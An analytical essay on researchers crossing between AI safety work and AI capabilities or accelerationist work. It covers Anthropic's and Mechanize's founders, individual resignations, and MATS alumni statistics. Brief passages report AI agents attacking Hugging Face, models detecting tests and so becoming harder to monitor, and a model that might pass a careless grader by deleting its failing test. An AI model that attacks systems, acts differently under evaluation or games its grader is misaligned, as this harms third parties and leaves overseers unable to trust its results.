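In a long essay published in January 2026, Amodei still positioned himself between two camps. He warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks, as Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reports. He wanted democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe.

By September he had become more cautious. "We must slow the pace", Amodei wrote, at which companies improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned swarm might do if it were more capable. He proposed three steps:

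1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Those governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models, and in November he again rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. But he now wanted legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems could build their successors.

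Amodei might not give up much to slow the AI race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning that race, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic filed its prospectus for investors the following month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that the company will not slow down alone. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

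The prospectus also warns that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning adds little evidence about what the founders believe, since companies going public have legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong. Amodei's essays are better evidence of his public position, because nobody required him to write them.

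### What kind of crossing this was

Training frontier models is capabilities work when judged by its direct aim, and Anthropic's first announcement put "more capable" before "reliable". The founders' safety motives may be sincere, but they don't change the direct aim of the work. Dario Amodei therefore made a role crossing, from writing about safety problems to running a company that builds some of the most powerful models in the world.

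Dario Amodei moved from safety research into scaling while he was at OpenAI, when his safety team took it up some time before he left. Founding Anthropic gave him more control over work he was already doing.

None of the other seven founders is a clear case of a safety researcher who switched to capabilities work. Olah did not switch, since he studied the internal workings of models before, during and after his time at OpenAI. Daniela Amodei and Clark came from outside AI research. Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Mann seem to have taken up scaling and safety together, and there is no clear record that any of them gave up an earlier safety job.

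None of this amounts to an advocacy crossing. The best evidence for one is Anthropic's opposition to the first version of SB 1047, but the company asked for a weaker safety law, while an accelerationist would want few or no restrictions. Since then, Dario Amodei's public position has moved further from accelerationism. Critics can reasonably say that his company's conduct matters more than his essays, but as far as the record shows, his role crossing did not give him accelerationist colleagues.

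### Movement among the frontier labs

Fletcher and Khan place the founding of Anthropic within a network that connects about 60 named people, mostly in leading roles, to around 40 organisations. OpenAI is at the centre, and many of its early researchers came from Google Brain. They conclude that the world of frontier AI is "deeply insular", with a few people carrying the same ideas and habits from lab to lab.

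They also claim that safety-minded people tend to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new companies, while commercially minded people stay or come back. Their examples include Sutskever, who left to found Safe Superintelligence, and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team with him. Leike left in May 2024, criticised the company's safety culture and joined Anthropic. Three researchers who had helped start Thinking Machines Lab returned to OpenAI together in January 2026.

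The method cannot support conclusions this broad. Fletcher and Khan started with today's dominant AI products and worked backwards to the people and decisions behind them. People who built the same few products will naturally have worked at the same few companies. A researcher who spent a whole career at a university, or left AI altogether, was much less likely to be included. Fletcher and Khan do not explain how they chose the 60 people.

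Their network also mixes jobs, research collaborations and investments, so a large funder can look as well connected as someone who has worked at five labs. They call it dense without giving the number of links. With 60 people and 40 organisations, there are 2,400 possible person-employer pairs. If everyone had worked at three of the organisations, the network would contain 180 of them, or 7.5 percent. Judging whether that is high would require the figure for a comparable industry, such as biotechnology or chip design, which they don't provide.

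The claim about safety-minded departures has a similar gap, because Fletcher and Khan name people who left OpenAI but do not count those who stayed. To test the claim, they would need to know what share of OpenAI's safety staff left and what share of its other staff did. They would also have to classify people by their work before they moved, because otherwise joining Anthropic could itself become the evidence that someone was safety-minded. Several of their cases fit the pattern poorly. Most of the founders of Thinking Machines left OpenAI after working on improving GPT-4o, one of its main products. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading developer of RLHF, went to Anthropic but left within about six months to join Thinking Machines.

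Fletcher and Khan also make some factual mistakes. They say that Musk founded the Future of Life Institute, but he was one of its donors. They also misspell the name of Lilian Weng, OpenAI's former head of safety research, in one passage about her.

The individual job moves that Fletcher and Khan list still make it very likely that many leaders of the main labs know one another. But the two researchers don't record who argues publicly for faster AI, so their network can't show how many of these people link the safety circle to accelerationists. The network also stops in early 2026, so it leaves out Jacob Coxon's later resignation from Anthropic over safety, a departure in the opposite direction from the one they describe.

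## Three Epoch AI researchers who founded Mechanize

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had all worked at Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that depended on AI safety donors. In April 2025 they announced Mechanize, a start-up that helps frontier labs train models to do people's jobs. This was a much bigger change than the one made by Anthropic's founders, who were already building large models when they left OpenAI. Within days of the announcement, a campaigner had publicly called Besiroglu a traitor.

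### Epoch AI

Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022. Its researchers forecast how AI will affect the economy and measure how fast AI is improving, for example by tracking how much computing power companies use to train models. Open Philanthropy was one of its main funders. Epoch asked for donations and advertised jobs on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists.

This kind of research is useful to people who disagree about AI. A forecast of computing power can help a government decide when to introduce safety rules and help a lab plan its next model. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, pointed out that *AI 2027* relies heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with its scenario. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* reports that Epoch disclosed in December 2024 that OpenAI had supported one of its benchmarks, which OpenAI then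 used to launch its o3 model. Critics thought Epoch should have been more open about the arrangement.

People therefore disagreed about whether Epoch had ever been a safety organisation. Sevilla said he had started Epoch to gather better evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. By the time Mechanize launched, he favoured faster development on balance, so that people could benefit sooner. He worried less about a violent AI takeover than about a few people gaining too much power, or humanity gradually losing its influence. He stressed that his staff held a range of views.

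### What Mechanize sells

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, said their goal was "the full automation of the economy". They expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary work rather than from "geniuses in a data center". They estimated that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, $18 trillion of it in the United States, and called the potential market "absurdly large". They wanted full automation as soon as possible, a point Besiroglu repeated at an event in San Francisco that June, according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025).

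The product is a simulated piece of work, which engineers call a reinforcement learning environment. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026) describes its three parts: a written instruction, a working codebase, and a grader that decides whether the model did the job. A model might have to fix a bug or add a feature. One engineer spends about a week on each task, mostly making the grader fair and hard to cheat. A careless grader might pass a model that deleted the test it was failing.

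The lab then uses the grade to train the model. Suppose a model tries the same task eight times and succeeds twice. One common method subtracts the average grade, 0.25, from each attempt's grade. The two successes score 1 − 0.25, or 0.75, and the six failures score −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Labs therefore need a steady supply of new tasks that their models can only sometimes do.

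Mechanize sells the environments to leading labs, starting with software engineering, and does not train models itself. Labs buy them to make models more capable, so this is capabilities work. It still resembles the benchmark design that Epoch's staff did, because a lab can use the same task and grader to measure a model or to train it. In May 2026 Mechanize released its own test, which gives a model 24 hours to write a working emulator of the Game Boy Advance, an old handheld games console, according to ifeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

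### The backers

Mechanize's early backers were individuals, several of whom had links to the safety circle or to labs. The company lists six, and Arab Times adds Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Three more people invested in 2026.

| Backer | Relevant position |
|---|---|
| Nat Friedman | Former head of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code |
| Daniel Gross | Co-founder of Safe Superintelligence |
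| Patrick Collison | Head of Stripe and an early promoter of progress studies |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Podcaster who interviews AI researchers of all opinions |
| Sholto Douglas | Researcher at Anthropic |
| Marcus Abramovitch | Manager of a cryptocurrency hedge fund and an active effective altruist |
| Jeff Dean | Google's chief scientist until the summer of 2026 |
| Marco Mascorro (2026) | Has been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz |
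| Adam D'Angelo (2026) | Head of the question site Quora; has sat on OpenAI's board |
| Devendra Chaplot (2026) | AI researcher who has worked at the French lab Mistral |

Abramovitch's investment is a real tie, though shared investors are often weak evidence that people know each other. He disclosed the investment on the EA Forum while defending the founders, who in his view had engaged with arguments about AI risk more than most people. He also explained his lack of alarm on safety grounds, saying he was far more worried about labs trying to build geniuses in a data centre than about AI that does economically useful work.

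Another forum user doubted that anyone could automate the whole economy without also speeding up the race to superintelligence. Mechanize's first market, software engineering, supports this objection because it is a large part of AI research. A model that learns software engineering from Mechanize's tasks can help a lab build the next model.

Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, a page that tracks company announcements, lists Mascorro by name but does not mention his firm, so his investment may not indicate a link to the best-known accelerationist investor.

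Mechanize announced its 2026 round on 24 April, raising $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, including the new money. ifeng and The Next Web give the same figures, but both probably got them from the company. At those figures, the new investors bought about 1.8 percent of Mechanize, so the valuation reflects what three people would pay for a small stake, not what a buyer would have paid for the whole company.

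### The deal with Google

In August 2026 Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, a company of about 35 people. Google would hire some of the staff and pay for a non-exclusive licence, so Mechanize could still sell the same technology to others. The Next Web explains that the sum, three times Mechanize's April valuation, could cover licence fees, salaries and payments to founders and investors. It was not a purchase price, and Mechanize would remain independent.

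Business Insider reported in September that the deal was complete. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, cites Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile, which says he started at Google DeepMind in August. More than ten Mechanize engineers also joined, and most of them work on mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and its final tuning. Guive Assadi took over as Mechanize's chief executive. The $1.5 billion figure comes from the negotiations, and Sina gives no final price.

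Erdil was also working at DeepMind by November. Sina refers to Mechanize losing its founding team but does not mention Barnett. Dean had left Google days before the talks became public, and none of these accounts suggests he was involved in them.

Besiroglu and Erdil gained many colleagues who work on AI safety when they joined DeepMind. In a company that large, this is a weak tie, much weaker than the one they already had through Epoch.

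### The charge of betrayal

Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, replied to Besiroglu's announcement on X, "You are a traitor". *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Barnett had already left Epoch by then, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month. Two of the founders were therefore still on Epoch's staff when they launched a company that might profit from what they had learned there.

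Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, complained that the launch came close to confirming that Epoch's research was "directly feeding into frontier capability work". He also wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks. Epoch reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck.

Critics on the EA Forum disagreed about what the founders had done wrong. One wrote that they had taken money from people who wanted to slow AI down and were now using the results to speed it up. Another reader objected that the funders had instead wanted to understand trends in AI without accidentally helping labs. The first critic accepted the correction but still thought that Barnett must have used his knowledge of those trends to decide that an AI company would be profitable. This critic blamed Besiroglu more, because as a co-founder of Epoch he had more responsibility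 for what donors believed about it.

Some critics were more worried about future grants. Funders who want good forecasts need to support researchers with a range of opinions, including people who doubt that AI is dangerous. If a few of those researchers use their reputation to start an AI company, funders may begin to insist that the researchers they support share their views. One critic called this burning the commons, because it would hurt everyone who relied on funders' trust.

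In February 2023 Epoch was seeking enough money to last until September 2025, so its leaders could have described their views honestly when they asked for it and then changed their minds before spending it all. A forum user asked whether a nonprofit in that position should offer to return some of the money, but thought it was a good reply that donors had paid for forecasts and data and had received them.

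### Barnett's defence

In a long reply to critics, Barnett denied ever using money meant for slowing AI to speed it up. He wrote that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. He thought it absurd that a researcher should have to follow the opinions of an employer's past donors forever. He still considered himself an effective altruist because he shared the movement's values and disagreed with most of its members only about whether to slow AI.

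One critic noticed that the word "meaningful" left Barnett's statement open to interpretation. Barnett found the continued questions unfair, since nobody had offered evidence against him. He had compared the reaction to a cult's behaviour, but later admitted that the comparison had probably made the argument more heated.

Another forum user thought Barnett was exaggerating what the critics wanted. This user argued that people often accept a temporary, not lifelong, duty not to go straight from taking someone's money to working for the other side. The user would still probably have cleared Barnett of wrongdoing. Several effective altruists also disavowed Elmore's words, and some objected when Barnett called her a prominent member of their community.

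Little evidence supports the accusation that Mechanize took Epoch's work. Nobody in the dispute identified a dataset or tool that had moved to the company, and Epoch publishes much of its research, so rivals could read it too. But the founders took skills, reputations and contacts that safety donors had helped pay for, so those donors indirectly supported capabilities work. Whether that was a betrayal depends largely on what the founders had led the donors to expect.

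### What the founders wrote before 2025

A defender of Barnett argued that he had not betrayed the cause of slowing AI, because he had publicly argued against it for at least two and a half years. If all three founders had long wanted faster AI, they changed jobs in 2025 without changing their views.

In December 2022, when artists were protesting against AI image generators, Barnett advised effective altruists not to ally with them to hold the technology back. In a September 2023 EA Forum debate on whether to pause AI, he warned that a pause could become indefinite and do great harm. Any donor who followed the forum could have read both posts.

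In 2019 Barnett published a thought experiment on LessWrong about how training can give an AI the wrong goal. An agent learns to open chests in a maze where keys are scarce, so collecting every key it finds is a good strategy. In a maze with more keys than chests, the agent may keep collecting keys it has no use for. Safety researchers later built and tested a version of this maze. Barnett was clearly interested in the technical problems of AI safety, but that doesn't mean he wanted companies to slow down.

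The earlier evidence for Besiroglu and Erdil is weaker. In 2023 they wrote a long review of whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They found this plausible if AI could replace human workers across the economy, but thought high confidence was unjustified. Mechanize's announcement relies on the same idea of explosive growth, but predicting such growth is different from calling for it to come sooner, since someone who feared AI could have published the same forecast.

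A forum user who listened to several podcasts from early 2025 noticed that Barnett and Erdil came close to openly laughing at the traditional arguments for an AI catastrophe, and concluded that Mechanize's founders had never accepted those arguments or felt part of the safety community. This is one person's impression, and the podcasts came out shortly before Mechanize launched, so they can't show what the founders believed when donors first supported Epoch.

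Barnett therefore made a role crossing but not an advocacy crossing. Besiroglu and Erdil also made role crossings, from measuring AI to improving it. They may have made advocacy crossings too, because their call to automate the economy as soon as possible goes well beyond their earlier forecasts, or they may have said in public what they had believed for years. These three cases don't show how common such moves are among people who start out in safety-funded jobs.

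### Erdil's conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo

On 27 November 2026, Erdil appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*. Patel had expected a debate, but the two guests agreed on much more than he thought they would (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how likely recursive self-improvement is to take off soon. In the scenario they discussed, a lab with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data uses its AI systems to make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that such a takeoff would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent.

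Patel writes that they did not consider this a huge difference. They agreed that either number was high enough for the world to need a sensible plan for how AI might transform it. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary to make superintelligence go well.

They still disagreed about what to do now. Erdil thought it was too early to pause. Kokotajlo thought misaligned AI systems would probably be in charge within a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially. They also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people and how reassuring it was that today's systems mostly seem nice.

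The podcast alone is a weak tie, and its host was one of Mechanize's investors. But Erdil and Kokotajlo had already debated AI's future in a written dialogue on LessWrong in November 2023, which Habryka helped run. They estimated when AI would be able to do 99 percent of the jobs that people could then do entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was about four years away, and Erdil's was about forty years away, in the 2060s. Three years later, Erdil's median for full automation, a more demanding standard, was 2040.

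## Individuals who changed sides, in both directions

The founders of Anthropic and Mechanize changed jobs in groups. Six other well-known people moved alone or, in one case, as a pair. Three moved towards faster AI or away from predictions of doom, and three towards caution. Only Yudkowsky completely reversed his public position.

| Person | Before | After | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Safety researcher at OpenAI | Runs an AI hedge fund | Role, in part |
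| Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope | Alignment researchers | Alignment researchers who argue that AI is easy to control | Neither |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Wanted superintelligence as soon as possible | Wants governments to ban it | Advocacy |
| Jacob Coxon | Trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic | Publicly criticises both | Neither, but a new advocate of caution |
| Igor Babuschkin | Co-founder of xAI | Funds safety research and AI start-ups | Role, in part |

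### Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund

Aschenbrenner spent his early career entirely within the safety circle. Goldman (2025) recounts in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* that Aschenbrenner co-founded Columbia University's EA chapter and then worked at the FTX Future Fund. His few colleagues there included William MacAskill, a co-founder of EA, and Avital Balwit, now Dario Amodei's chief of staff. In 2023, after FTX collapsed, he joined OpenAI's superalignment team, Sutskever and Leike's group for controlling AI smarter than people.

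OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. He replied that he had only sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety. He thought he was fired for writing a memo about OpenAI's weak defences against foreign spies, but OpenAI denied that this was the reason. On either account, he left the team because he was fired, not because he had stopped worrying about AI.

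Two months later he published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, and launched a hedge fund with the same name. The fund buys shares in companies that should gain from AI, such as chipmakers and power suppliers, and bets against companies that might lose. Its first backers included Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Patrick Collison. Carl Shulman became its head of research. He is a forecaster with long-standing ties to AI safety who had once worked at a Thiel hedge fund.

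The fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and about $45 billion at its peak in July 2026. That month its bets, many made with borrowed money, went wrong, and it had to sell much of its portfolio to the investment firm Citadel. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) gives the gain for the year to September, which implies that investors' money had grown more than fivefold by the end of June (1.885 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 5.4). In his letter to investors, Aschenbrenner promised to take fewer risks and to avoid "existential risk", by which he meant the end of the fund.

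Aschenbrenner told Dwarkesh Patel that "capital will really matter" in the decade after AGI arrives. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and his former roommate, gave Goldman another reason for the fund, calling it a "theory of change" because Aschenbrenner could gain credibility in finance by betting his own money on his forecasts.

Many safety researchers were unconvinced. One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner either no longer took the risk of extinction seriously or was being disingenuous. But someone can think AI is very dangerous and still expect the companies that build it to be very profitable. A former EA strategist objected that a fund this large provides the industry with meaningful amounts of capital. This applies more to the fund's private investments, which have included Anthropic, than to its listed shares, because most of the money paid for a listed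 share goes to the seller.

Aschenbrenner left safety research for a job that profits from AI's growth, but he doesn't build AI himself. He rejects the accelerationist label. At the end of his 2024 essay, he dismissed e/acc's supporters as dilettantes and called his own position "AGI realism". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him at OpenAI, was less worried about Aschenbrenner's opinions than about accelerationists in Washington using the essay.

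### Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope

Belrose and Pope came to disagree with many of their colleagues without leaving the field. In 2023 Belrose was at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, studying the inner workings of models. Pope had helped develop shard theory, an account of how training gives an AI its values.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) gave safety reasons for opposing a pause, in the same EA Forum debate that Barnett joined. Belrose argued that researchers learn to align AI by testing their ideas on real models, so a pause would leave them stuck with weak models. Before GPT-3, in Belrose's view, they had mostly produced theory that turned out to be of little use.

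Chips would also keep improving during a pause. Belrose estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI could improve in a sudden leap that left little time to correct mistakes. Belrose called such leaps "very scary" and thought nearly all of the risk from misaligned AI came from them.

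Belrose based this optimism on what the essay calls the white box argument. Developers can read and change every number inside a model, whereas parents can't see or edit the connections in a child's brain. During training, an algorithm works out how to adjust each number to improve the model's behaviour. Belrose thought this would almost certainly weaken any secret plan to harm people, because such a plan wouldn't help the model earn good ratings. A weakness of the argument is that developers can read every number without understanding what the numbers do together.

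In late 2023 Belrose and Pope launched a website called AI Optimists with a joint essay, "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. A much more pessimistic writer welcomed their "substantive and productive discourse" in a reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of this reply saw reasonable hope of using each generation of AI to help align a smarter one, but didn't believe that the chance of failure was below 1 percent without a concrete plan for doing so. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* was less friendly and accused Belrose and Pope of misrepresenting what people were worried about.

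The comparison with e/acc came from Scott Alexander, who in January 2024 described the AI Optimists site as "like e/acc, except they've thought about it a lot". *Nora Belrose*, a wiki page that collects passages from Astral Codex Ten, includes the quotation. Alexander meant it as a recommendation and said he would contact Belrose and Pope first if he wanted to hold a debate. There is no sign that either accepted the e/acc label, and they chose the name "AI Optimists" for themselves.

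Belrose and Pope don't fit the accelerationist label well either. Opposing a pause is different from wanting AI to develop faster with few or no restrictions. Dario Amodei makes much the same argument against a pause in 2023, but he now wants companies to slow down. Belrose and Pope also stayed in touch with the safety circle, publishing on its forums and arguing with its members there.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky

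In 1996 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, argued in an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" that humanity's only responsibility was to create something smarter than itself, which could solve every other problem, including disease and poverty. His institute began with the same aim.

He later explained in a series of blog posts why he had changed his mind. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and then do it. In the early 2000s he realised that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still pursue a goal that was worthless or deadly to people. Unless someone first worked out how to give it good goals, building it sooner would only bring the disaster forward.

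By 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on training the largest models. Belrose quotes him advising governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce it. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Torres calls the two circles a family, and the best example for this view is Yudkowsky, who went from one extreme to the other. But he changed his mind roughly two decades before e/acc existed, and he didn't leave one community for another, since many readers of his early essays stayed with him and became the first rationalists. His history shows that the two sides share an origin, but not whether people still move between them.

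### Jacob Coxon

Coxon had spent three years doing capabilities work at OpenAI and then Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself.

Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He was hopeful that American labs could agree to slow down together, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

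He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared that competition would eventually force it to. He also said models were becoming harder to monitor because they could detect tests.

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received shares. Giving them up makes it harder to dismiss the warning as a way to raise Anthropic's value. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if governments adopted the ban he suggested.

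There is no record of Coxon arguing for faster AI before he resigned. Like most lab employees, he seems to have belonged to neither circle before he joined the public campaign for caution. That makes him a new recruit to the safety side rather than a former accelerationist. He had not taken a safety job when he resigned, so he had not changed sides through his work either.

### Igor Babuschkin

Babuschkin worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before helping Musk found xAI in 2023. In August 2025 he announced that he was leaving to start Babuschkin Ventures, which would support AI safety research and invest in AI start-ups. He said the idea came from a dinner with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, where they discussed building AI safely so that children could flourish.

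The dinner is a good example of a social tie that may have affected a career. A leading safety campaigner knew a founder of a frontier lab well enough to discuss his future with him. But Babuschkin didn't denounce xAI or call for a pause. He praised his former colleagues, and some of his new firm's money was meant for companies that build AI. At most, he partly changed roles, from building models to funding both safety research and new products.

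### Departures that are not crossings

People who resign have not necessarily changed sides. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, the head of Safeguards Research at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* quotes the letter's warning that "the world is in peril" and reports that Sharma had found it hard to make sure the organisation's principles guided what it did.

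Sharma's departure was neither a role crossing nor an advocacy crossing. Sharma left to study poetry rather than to work on capabilities, and the letter was, if anything, more alarmed about AI than most of what Anthropic publishes. Someone counting resignations would still record that a senior safety researcher had left, and might wrongly conclude that Sharma had joined the accelerationists.

Scripps News covers Sharma alongside Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week. Hitzig objected to plans to put advertising in ChatGPT because the ads might use what people had confided to the chatbot to influence them. Her concern is serious, but it isn't about AI causing a catastrophe.

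Reporters can also get a person's old job wrong. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) calls the poetry student a "fellow safety researcher" of Coxon's, but Coxon's thread describes three years of pretraining research. Anyone relying on that column would list Coxon as a safety researcher who quit, when he actually quit capabilities work.

### Why a list of names cannot give a rate

People remember when a researcher changes sides, but hardly anyone writes about one who keeps the same job and opinions for ten years. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 researchers change sides, and that journalists write about half of those 20 but only 1 percent of the other 980. Their articles will feature 10 researchers who switched and about 10 who didn't. A reader might think that half of all researchers change sides, when the true figure in this example is 2 percent.

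More generally, let *r* be the share of people who change sides, *c* the chance that a convert gets publicity and *s* the chance that someone who stays does. Converts then make up this share of the people in the news:

*rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*s*)

A list of converts isn't enough to calculate the rate of conversion, because a longer list could come from a higher rate or from more thorough reporting.

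Publicity also varies enormously between similar events. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, puts Coxon's thread at 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received. Leike was far more senior than Coxon. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that people had given similar warnings before. Newton suggests that the public was more willing to listen after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic was also heading for what could be the largest IPO in history.

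Such lists leave out people like Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, but he stayed at Anthropic because he believed it was trying its best. He had given similar warnings for years, but they drew far less attention until he repeated one in support of someone who was quitting. Amodei also said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and he kept running the company.

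The same fears therefore led one person to resign and others to stay. Hubinger is evidence against concluding from Coxon's thread that anyone at Anthropic who is frightened enough will leave. To estimate how many people leave, a researcher would need a full list of staff from a particular year and would have to find out what each of them did next.

### Comparing the two directions

The three examples in each direction are well known, so the even split is not evidence of how many people move in total. Moves towards caution may be easier to notice, because someone who resigns to warn the public wants publicity. A safety researcher who joins a team that trains models may only change a job title online. But a move in that direction can become famous if it makes someone rich, as Aschenbrenner's did.

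Even accurate totals could mislead, because the two groups differ in size. If 10 people moved each way between 500 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, the net flow would be zero, but 2 percent of the safety researchers would have moved, compared with 0.1 percent of the capabilities researchers.

Money probably makes it easier to move towards building or investing in AI than away from it. Aschenbrenner raised billions of dollars after leaving safety research, while Coxon gave up shares in a company that went public ten weeks later. But money doesn't explain every case. Belrose and Pope had no obvious financial reason to disagree with their colleagues, and Babuschkin had already co-founded a valuable company, so he could afford to spend some of his time and money on safety.

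None of the six is known to have moved between the safety circle and e/acc. Aschenbrenner comes closest to linking the safety circle to people who want faster AI, through his investors. Friedman, Gross and Collison backed both his fund and Mechanize, supporting people who had left jobs in AI safety or at a safety-funded nonprofit. Aschenbrenner's former roommate, Douglas, also invested in Mechanize. The four appear to belong to a small network of people who know and fund those who leave the safety circle, though their investments alone don't make them accelerationists.

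## Where trained safety researchers go to work

The staff of a training programme know the name of everyone they have trained, so its alumni are a better guide to how common changing sides is than a list of famous converts. The largest such programme in AI safety is MATS, which began in the winter of 2021–22 and runs mainly in Berkeley and London. It pairs researchers for about three months with experienced mentors, some of whom work on safety at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. MATS had 631 alumni by the summer of 2026.

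### The 2024 survey

In the first half of 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes what they were doing. Seventy-two, or 46 percent, replied. Of these, 35 had jobs or internships in alignment or control (keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it has bad aims), and another 21 were doing alignment research independently. Together, these two groups made up 78 percent of respondents. Only one person reported working on AI capabilities.

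MATS originally gave the capabilities figure as 7 percent and listed five people. It later removed two of them as outside the survey's scope because they had not finished the programme before the winter of 2023–24. Two of the remaining three first filled in the survey in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Adding them would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1 percent. MATS called that misleading, because several other alumni had also replied late and this would add only the ones with capabilities jobs. That is a fair objection, but including all the late replies would have resolved it better.

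MATS also published how the three described their work. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, which is clearly capabilities work. Another did "alignment and pretraining" there. The third worked at an incubator, helping start-ups that improve AI safety, which many people wouldn't call capabilities work.

One person out of 72 is too few for a precise estimate. The upper end of a 95 percent interval is the true rate *p* at which a random sample of 72 would have only a 2.5 percent chance of containing one capabilities worker or none:

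(1 − *p*)⁷² + 72*p*(1 − *p*)⁷¹ = 0.025

The upper end of the range is about 7.5 percent, and a similar calculation puts the lower end at 0.04 percent. So even if the respondents had been a random sample, the survey would have been compatible with any share of people doing capabilities work from almost zero to about one in 13.

The 72 alumni who responded were not a random sample, because alumni chose whether to reply. Someone who had joined a pretraining team might have felt awkward telling a safety charity, and so not replied. If the 72 were 46 percent of all alumni, there were about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 didn't reply. One respondent did capabilities work, so if a share *q* of the nonrespondents did too, the share among all alumni was (1 + 85*q*)/157.

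| Capabilities share among those who didn't answer | Share among all alumni |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 11.5% |

Non-response could therefore matter more than sampling error. Nothing in the survey shows which row is closest to the truth.

### Newer figures from MATS

In its call for applications for autumn 2026, MATS reported that 80 percent of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. Its next call, for winter 2027, gave 75 percent for everyone who graduated before 2026, as does the MATS website. The newer figure includes 2025 graduates, some of whom may still have been looking for work, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that people left the field. If there were as many 2025 graduates as earlier graduates, and 80 percent of the earlier graduates still worked in safety or security, then 70 percent of the 2025 graduates would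 work there too.

Some of the other 20 or 25 percent go back to unrelated academic research or take ordinary jobs rather than work on capabilities. A separate figure comes closer to measuring how many people move from safety training into capabilities work. In a 2026 discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker whose team funds MATS, one commenter wrote that "our alumni" were employed in safety and capabilities roles at a ratio of 8 to 1.

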